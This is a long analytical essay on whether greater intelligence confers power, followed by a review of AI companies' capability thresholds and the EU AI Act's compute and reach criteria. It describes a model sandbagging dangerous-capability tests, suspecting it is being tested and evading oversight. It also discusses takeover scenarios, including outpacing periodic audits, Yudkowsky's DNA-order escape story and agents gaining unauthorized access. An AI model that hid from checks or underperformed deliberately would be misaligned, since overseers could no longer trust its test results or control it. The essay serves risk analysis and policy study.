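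They apply this to Bostrom's list. Hacking, technology research and economic productivity are the work of engineers, scientists and middle managers, who don't usually end up in charge. Intelligence amplification may depend more on getting extra computers than on having better ideas. They expect the advantage to be smallest in strategizing, the only item on the list that is the work of leaders.

The argument concerns two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other made up entirely of AI. If most of AI's usefulness comes from tasks whose results people can check, the firm with the human leader gets nearly all of that benefit. The all-AI firm would win easily only if long-range planning gave it a large extra advantage.

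Training is another reason for their doubts. If a system gets a reward only at the end of a long series of actions, and each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, it completes 100 actions about 37% of the time. It completes 1,000 about once in 23,000 attempts, so it rarely has a success to learn from. They wrote that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games. That is now out of date, since developers use it widely for coding and mathematics, but a computer can check the answers to those tasks fairly soon. METR's finding that models are weaker at judgement than at coding also fits their view.

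The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy thinks they misapply chaos theory. Chaos erases differences in systems that stay within fixed bounds, as the weather does, but wealth and technology can keep growing for a very long time. A company that grows by 4% a year will be about 2.6 times as large after a century as one that started equal and grew by 3%, even if nobody could have predicted the growth in any particular year. Barak answered that the predictable part of such a process usually follows a simple rule, such as reinvesting profits, so people could follow it as well as an AI could. He may be right, but following a simple rule a little better for a long time could still make somebody very powerful.

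Another LessWrong reader made a point that seems more important for judging risk. A system with no advantage at long plans could still use its advantage at short tasks, for example by breaking into as many computers as possible. Barak and Edelman would answer that people with their own short-term AI could secure those computers first. That might well work, but our safety would then depend on how good the defences are, not on the system's weakness at long-range planning.

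### What the test scores of Swedish chief executives show

If quick, accurate thinking reliably brought power, we would expect the people who run large organisations to have exceptional test scores. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, checks this using records from Sweden's army, which used to test nearly every man in the country at age 18. The records cover 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point from 2004 to 2010.

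The cognitive test covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists also interviewed each man and scored his noncognitive ability, which includes emotional stability, initiative and willingness to take responsibility. The table shows how the median chief executive of a large company (assets above about $1.3 billion) compared with the population.

| Measure | Share of the population below him |
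|---|---|
| Height | 74% |
| Cognitive ability | 83% |
| Noncognitive ability | 92% |
| All three combined | 95% |
| Pay | 99.9% |

About one person in six therefore had a higher cognitive score than the typical head of a large company, but only one in a thousand had higher pay. These chief executives earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and the three traits together explained only about a tenth of the difference. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief executive. Many of them had chosen careers in management, so a lack of interest can't fully explain why so few of them ran large companies.

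Barak and Edelman rely on a study by Dal Bó and colleagues, which used the same army tests. On a nine-point scale, doctors averaged 7.4, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, and mayors averaged 6.2. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman expect AI's main advantage to be processing information quickly, which is roughly what such tests measure in people. If leadership depended mainly on that ability, they say, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

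This last step is weak. As one of their readers pointed out, if anything else matters to success, selecting for it will pull down the average intelligence of the people who succeed. The Swedish figures can show how strong this effect is. Adams and colleagues estimated that noncognitive ability had a weight of 58% in who became a chief executive, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. If the three traits were unrelated, someone at the 95th percentile of the combined score would typically have a cognitive score at about the

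$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.31}{\sqrt{0.58^2+0.31^2+0.12^2}}\times 1.645\right) \approx 78\text{th}$$

percentile, where $\Phi$ converts standard deviations above the average into a percentile. So we should expect leaders with good but unremarkable scores even though intelligence helps at every level.

Intelligence does seem to help people become chief executives. Chief executives of larger companies had higher cognitive scores, and 17% of those at large companies scored in the top 4% of the population. A man in that top group was about five times as likely as other men to reach such a job. This doesn't prove that intelligence was the cause, because intelligent men may also have had richer parents or more education. The traits the study measured explained even less of what chief executives did with their companies than of who got the job.

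A second reply is that the data stop at the upper end of the human range. Even if charm and luck matter more than intelligence among people, a system far more intelligent than any person might still have a huge advantage. Swedish army records can neither support nor rule out this possibility.

A third reply, suggested by Yudkowsky's remark about guns, is that emotional stability and initiative also come from the brain, so an AI system could have them. Patel agrees that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. If we count these traits as intelligence, the link with power becomes much stronger. But then an assessor can't measure intelligence with puzzles and science questions, which mostly test the ability that mattered less in Sweden.

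### Authority, trust and groups

Patel thinks power comes mainly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Trump is powerful because he gets his authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who finds that intelligence is only modestly related to income for individuals but strongly related to success for nations.

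A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast version of the essay asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Presumably they couldn't, so intelligence can be necessary for power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent. The same reader thought the comparison between individuals and nations should worry us, because a single AI can copy itself and share what it learns, which makes it more like a nation than an individual like Trevithick. Karnofsky's argument about many copies relies on the same idea.

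Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else by ordinary capitalist means, without any single AI outwitting the world. That would still shift a great deal of power to AI systems. So his essay is a better argument against one account of how AI will gain power than against the claim that it will gain power.

The second premise is true in a weaker form. Greater intelligence tends to bring more resources and influence to a system that already has some way to earn money, make things or gain people's trust. Among people, differences in intelligence explain only a small part of the differences in resources and influence.

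### Whether others could stop it

A system could gain power slowly enough for people to respond. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* distinguishes a rapid takeover, for instance through new technology or strategic scheming, from a gradual one in which AI systems accumulate resources more easily than people do.

The rapid version depends on how fast the system's resources grow compared with how often somebody checks. A system that starts with $1,000 and doubles its money every month will have about a billion dollars after 20 months. If auditors look every three months and have a 50% chance of noticing each time, the system has a 1.6% chance of getting past all six checks. If it doubles its money every week, it needs just 20 weeks and faces one check, so it has a 50% chance of going unnoticed. Greater intelligence could speed up the doubling or make the system better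 at hiding, and more frequent checks would work against both.

Carlsmith takes the danger seriously, but he says that going from seeking power to getting it is far from automatic, and that success depends on the opposition as well as the system. A system might hack brilliantly by today's standards and still fail against the defences of its own time. Building advanced technology can take laboratories, workers and factories that others would notice, and a semiconductor factory costs billions of dollars. A system that outperforms the best individual people may still not outperform the best organisations, especially when those organisations have AI too.

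In a discussion under *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, one writer argued that an AI system could take over only if it were close to the best at many things at once, including security, engineering and running large organisations, and that such a system is as unlikely as a person with all those skills. If one person in 1,000 were good enough at each of five unrelated skills, only one in a quadrillion would have all five. But a language model's skills are related, so multiplying the odds this way greatly exaggerates the difficulty. The writer on the other side noted that companies will want AI that can run a multinational corporation, which takes many of the same skills.

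Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to the step from intelligence to power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people can prevent a capable system from becoming a powerful one. An operator can give it only the access it needs for its job, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that halt it automatically, much as an automatic pause halted trading in 2010. None of this requires making the system less intelligent or first solving the problem of giving it good goals.

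### Humans and other animals

The usual reply is that chimpanzees couldn't have controlled humans by limiting what humans had access to. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide, apparently because people are more intelligent.

Carlsmith calls this argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to mice. A single person without education or tools might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. People also choose how to train AI systems and what to connect them to, a kind of control that chimpanzees never had over human evolution.

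The timing of humanity's rise to power also counts against the argument. People with brains like ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years before they had much more control over the world than other large animals. Barak and Edelman point out that wealth has grown enormously since the scientific revolution, even though human brains were no smaller before it and perhaps slightly larger. In their view, Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he was born later and could build on other people's work.

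There is strong reason to think that human power comes from accumulated knowledge and tools, and that individual intelligence is only one part of it. This offers only limited reassurance about AI, because a language model learns from much of what people have written and so doesn't need thousands of years to rediscover metalworking. But it still needs somebody to let it use tools, which early humans could pick up themselves.

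### Whether intelligence can get its own access

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a sufficiently intelligent system could obtain access that nobody meant to give it. In a hypothetical example from a 2008 book chapter by Yudkowsky, a system works out how proteins fold, emails designs to laboratories that make DNA to order, and uses payment or deception to get someone to mix what the laboratories send. The mixture forms tiny machines, which build better ones.

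DeepMind's AlphaFold has since largely done the first step, which many people considered the hard part, and it has no power over anyone. The remaining steps require a working design, a laboratory that doesn't screen its orders, and a person who doesn't ask questions. People can interfere with the last two directly. A more intelligent system would be better at getting around that interference, but each requirement gives defenders another chance to stop it.

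Real AI systems sometimes gain access that their operators tried to deny them, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. However, the networks that Mythos Preview took over in AISI's simulations had no active defenders. Barak and Edelman hope that AI will help people write far more software that they can mathematically prove secure. If it does, greater intelligence in the world as a whole could make unauthorized access harder to gain.

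Carlsmith notes that a system could rely heavily on peaceful means of gaining power, such as selling useful products and services, so theft may not be the main route. People would give the system money, computers and control over factories because they benefited. Nobody would be trying to stop it, so it wouldn't have to act faster than anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's controls would still work, but only if companies kept using them when a competitor with fewer controls was making more money.

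Narayanan and Kapoor have also accepted a limit to their view. In a November 2025 article with some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, they agreed that strong artificial general intelligence wouldn't be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. The two groups disagree largely about whether such systems are coming soon.

The third premise is therefore true only under certain conditions. A system with a large lead in intelligence could overcome its opponents if they rarely check what it is doing, leave weak points in their defences, or willingly hand over control. Nobody has shown that such a lead would be enough against people who did none of these things.

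### What to watch besides intelligence

Intelligence deserves close attention because a more intelligent system will usually be better at turning a little access to the world into more. But it doesn't follow from these weaker premises that intelligence is the single right quantity to watch. A system could be prepotent without it, and intelligence isn't enough to make a system dangerous if the system has no access to the world.

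Carlsmith's definition suggests directly testing the tasks that bring power. An assessor with good tests of persuasion and hacking has less need to guess at these skills from a general score. His list of routes to power also includes several things a company could count. The company could record how much money an agent controls, how many computers it can start, which machines and factories it can operate, how many people act on its instructions, and how long someone would take to notice if the agent misused any of these.

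Suppose two companies use the same model to pay their suppliers. One lets it spend up to $500 without approval and the other sets no limit. The second company's agent has far more power. Next year's model may be more intelligent, but the $500 limit could affect the first agent's power more than the upgrade does, as long as the new model can't find a way to change the limit.

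## How safety frameworks and laws turn measures into thresholds

AI companies' safety policies mostly describe a dangerous capability and the safeguards the company should have once a model reaches it. These safeguards depend on the model's capability, unlike a $500 spending limit, which restricts an agent however capable it is. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such safety policies and lists capability thresholds first among their shared elements.

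### What each company measures

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. The second covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19, and a model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

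The third threshold covers misaligned systems, whose goals conflict with what people want from them. To meet it, a system must have a moderate ability to work autonomously and evade oversight, and its users must rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. The same model could therefore meet the threshold at one company but not at another. The fourth threshold, automated research, covers models replacing Anthropic's researchers or greatly speeding up AI progress.

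Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" capability could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way it can reach Critical is by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

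Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses thresholds called "critical capability levels". Version 3.0 has levels for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research, and for a model's ability to understand its situation and get around human supervision. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some domains, according to Google DeepMind (2025). The table sorts the main thresholds by what they measure.

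| Threshold | Main measure | Harm in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known weapons | Uplift to people with basic training | Catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic: new weapons | Uplift to a well-funded team | COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic: misaligned systems | Autonomous work, plus access and reliance | Higher odds of a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic: automated research | Autonomous work, or pace of AI progress | Threats to international security |
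| OpenAI: weapons | Uplift to novices (High) or experts (Critical) | Severe |
| OpenAI: cyberattacks | Autonomous work | Severe |
| OpenAI: self-improvement | Uplift to researchers (High), or pace of AI progress (Critical) | Severe |
| Google DeepMind: weapons and cyberattacks | Uplift | Severe |
| Google DeepMind: manipulation | Change in people's beliefs and behaviour | Severe |
| Google DeepMind: AI research | Pace of AI progress, or autonomous work | None stated as a number |

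None of these thresholds is a score for general intelligence. They mostly cover physical reach indirectly, through what people do with a model's help. An exception is that a model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level for biology if it could operate connected equipment to make a biological threat without human help.

Companies have used test scores as triggers for further testing. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, said in 2024 that it would begin a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models scored over 50% on a public coding benchmark. Anthropic's earlier autonomy tests used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, a measure close to a time horizon. Anthropic stopped naming tests in its policy in October 2024 because tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or signal danger too early.

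That is a sensible reason, given how quickly benchmarks become saturated. But a threshold written in words leaves more to the judgement of the company applying it. Anthropic and OpenAI do fix the baseline for judging how much a model helps, which keeps small increases from adding up unnoticed. OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one who has the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

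### A threshold for the pace of progress

AI models can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research in either of two ways. The first is if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires that AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier rate, that the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause, and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

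The policy gives an example of what doubling means. Suppose that in an ordinary year a developer uses three times as much computing power and makes its methods three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Twice the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

$$9^2 = 81.$$

At METR's estimate of 1.9 times for Anthropic, the figure would be $9^{1.9}$, or about 65. The estimate is just below the threshold, but the threshold is within its confidence interval. Anthropic would also count a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

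This threshold comes closest to using a general capability score, because it refers to progress in "aggregate" capabilities. Unlike the others, it therefore needs a scale with equal steps. On the alternative scale that made steady progress on the Epoch index look like a yearly doubling, the annual gain would also double every year, so the threshold would seem to be crossed even though nothing unusual had happened. The computing power example helps by suggesting a scale, but Anthropic still has to convert its models' test results to it.

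Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough to cross the threshold, and changed the definition again in July. Anthropic now says the threshold hasn't been crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down enough to keep the overall pace the same, because the pace might then stay constant instead of accelerating. This is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway self-improvement, but it could also hide a growing dependence on AI to do research. Anthropic made the change a week before the date covered by its August risk report, and a company that can reword a threshold it is close to crossing needs outside reviewers.

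METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed this early-warning threshold. Cotra went further, saying the threshold appeared to have been crossed already, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish promising a report on where the company stands against its policy.

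### When a company can't rule a capability out

A threshold also needs a rule for uncertain cases, and the choice of rule can matter more than the next improvement in the test. For example, an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace would fall below a doubling threshold if Anthropic went by its best estimate, but would cross it if Anthropic had to be 95% confident that the pace had not doubled.

OpenAI has used the more cautious rule for cyberattacks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence in August that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the Critical threshold. In a separate announcement about frontier cyber capabilities, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability based on test results and expert assessments. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only as High.

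Ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold gets harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the research threshold it used at the time, but said the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. This seems the right response to an uncertain result, because if the model turned out to have crossed the threshold, the company would already have done some of the required work.

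It is less clear what a company must do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards for models that reach High, but the LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company hadn't yet specified its responses to Critical when it published version 2. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development.

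thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a dispute about this change. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included it in a list of criticisms because the company had given up its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic does still promise to delay if it has a clear lead, or if all its main competitors have strong safety measures. But in an ordinary close race, outsiders can't infer from a crossed threshold that the company will stop.

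### Capability and "reach" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Their providers must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A model belongs in the class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition comes closer than any of the other rules to a threshold for general intelligence, but the threshold is relative, since a model that qualifies today might be far behind the best in two years.

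The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria for this decision include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and autonomy, the number of tasks it can do without extra training, and the tools it can use.

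Another criterion is the model's "reach", which here means how widely people use it. The law presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Meeting this threshold counts towards the Commission's decision but doesn't automatically put the model in the special class.

Reach in this sense has little to do with intelligence. A mediocre model that 10,000 companies use for payroll could do a lot of damage if one flaw let an attacker into all of them. A highly intelligent model with no customers would score zero, but that score could be badly misleading. Anthropic expects its third threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with how its successors are trained or with the evidence about their safety. Counting customers works well for finding widespread dependence, but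 not for finding this danger.

The Commission's Code of Practice, from July 2025, explains how providers can meet the Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. It lists sources of systemic risk under three headings:

- **Capabilities** include hacking, persuasion, long-term planning, automating AI research and controlling physical systems.
- **Propensities** include a tendency to deceive, to resist changes to its goals, or to collude with other AI systems.
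- **Affordances**, which the Code groups with other outside factors, include access to tools and infrastructure, the amount of human oversight and the number of users.

The same danger can appear under more than one heading. In the payroll file example, an assessor would have to examine both the password in the settings file and the model's skill at using it. Under the Code, working speed is mostly an affordance, because extra computing power can make a model run faster and let more copies run at once.

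Companies that sign the Code must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may also use propensities or estimates of risk. Capabilities are easier to test before release, when nobody knows every tool that customers will connect. But a tier based only on capability won't change when a customer gives the model access to a factory, even though that access extends the model's physical reach.

### Training compute as a cheap filter

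The number $10^{25}$ is easier to picture as machine time. A chip that does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second would need about 800 years, so 10,000 of them would need about a month. For ordinary language models, a common approximation is

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{fragments of text}.$$

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments of text takes about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters trained on the same amount of text would exceed it.

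The best argument for using compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas a proper uplift trial takes months and needs a finished model. Compute also costs almost nothing to estimate, and a model can't lower the figure by deliberately failing tests. Since larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, a compute threshold covers most of the leading models and spares most small companies from expensive tests.

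The filter becomes less accurate as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example, a developer could match a $10^{25}$ model after two years with

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^2} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{24}$$

operations, well below the line. Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing, so models can be over the line and still be far behind the best. The Commission can change the number, but it has to keep doing so.

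Training compute also leaves out the computing done when people use a model, such as longer reasoning or repeated attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 roughly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings without further training, so a regulator who looked only at training compute would have missed the improvement.

Narrow models are the hardest to cover with a compute threshold. ESM3, a protein-design model from 2024, took about $10^{24}$ operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Even with more compute, it might not fall under the EU's rules, because under the Commission's guidance a model normally has to generate text, speech, images or video to count as general-purpose. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, set a threshold of $10^{23}$ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, low enough to cover ESM3, and $10^{26}$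 for others.

Compute seems a good way to decide which developers must run tests, as long as regulators have another way to catch narrow and unusually efficient models, but it is a poor substitute for the test results. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations to decide which models it covers. It defines catastrophic risk separately, by whether a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

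### Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon shows how a company gets from tests to a decision. The company first runs early-warning tests, which are meant to raise an alarm before a model reaches a critical capability level. Staff then assess more broadly the possible threats, the model's capabilities and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the framework, they consider the risk without safeguards before the steps to reduce it, so that good safeguards don't hide a dangerous capability.

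Google published the results for Argon in October 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the assessors first described how somebody might misuse the model, then compared it with the critical and tracked levels. They reached a conclusion only after considering outside tests and whether the model may have deliberately underperformed. They assessed cyberattacks and manipulation separately, then examined the defences against misuse, including how well these withstood jailbreaks.

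Assessing loss of control also required more than one test. The report compares Argon with the critical and tracked levels, then considers the risk as a whole and lists the assumptions behind its conclusion. A separate assessment of AI research found "no significant end-to-end acceleration". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

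The 88% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person would still have contributed to 88% of the changes even if AI had let programmers finish each one three times as fast. The steady index is much more relevant because it measures the pace of improvement directly. Argon's extra gain is harder to interpret because it is unclear how much came from AI and how much from the larger budget.

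In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This may be consistent with the October finding, because AI may be contributing more at Google while the overall pace stays the same, a situation that Anthropic's revised threshold excludes.

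### When limited capability is the main reason for low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) based its conclusion that risk was low on more than one kind of evidence. It makes eight claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent some kinds of catastrophe. If all of these claims were well supported, a mistake about one might not matter much.

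Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They were much less convinced by the evidence about alignment, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.

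To see why this makes the measure of capability so important, suppose a catastrophe requires three things: the model can cause it, the model tries to, and the safeguards fail. With invented probabilities, and treating each as conditional on the ones before it, the risk is

$$P = P(\text{can}) \times P(\text{tries}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail}).$$

If the first is 1% and the evidence shows only that each of the others is at most 50%, the risk is at most 0.25%. If the capability tests were wrong and the first figure should have been 50%, the limit rises to 12.5%, fifty times as high. If there had been good evidence that the model would try only 1% of the time, the same mistake would have left the risk at no more than 0.25%.

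Anthropic's policy allows the case for safety to be fairly simple and "rely heavily on capability limitations" when the risk first becomes plausible. This is sound if the limitations are real, because a model that can't do something won't do it, however it is prompted or supervised. But the evidence has to establish an upper limit on what the model can do, which is harder than showing what it has done.

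Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that these might change suddenly as models grow. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports the company's warning that a model might deliberately do badly on a dangerous-capability test, perhaps so that people would monitor it less. A low score could then result from the same misalignment that the tests were supposed to guard against. AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, considered that it might be in an alignment test. A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily fail deliberately, but its suspicion removes one reason to trust the result.

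An earlier review by METR (2026) covered a different danger, the catastrophic risk from automated research. METR concluded in May that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that this risk was very low. As with the later reviews, finding the argument weak didn't mean METR thought the risk was high.

Even a sound capability argument goes out of date, and Anthropic publishes a risk report only every three to six months. Its policy requires extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly more risk. If such a model had strong covert capabilities, Anthropic would have to rely on its monitoring and its evidence about the model's propensities, which METR found much less convincing than the capability argument.
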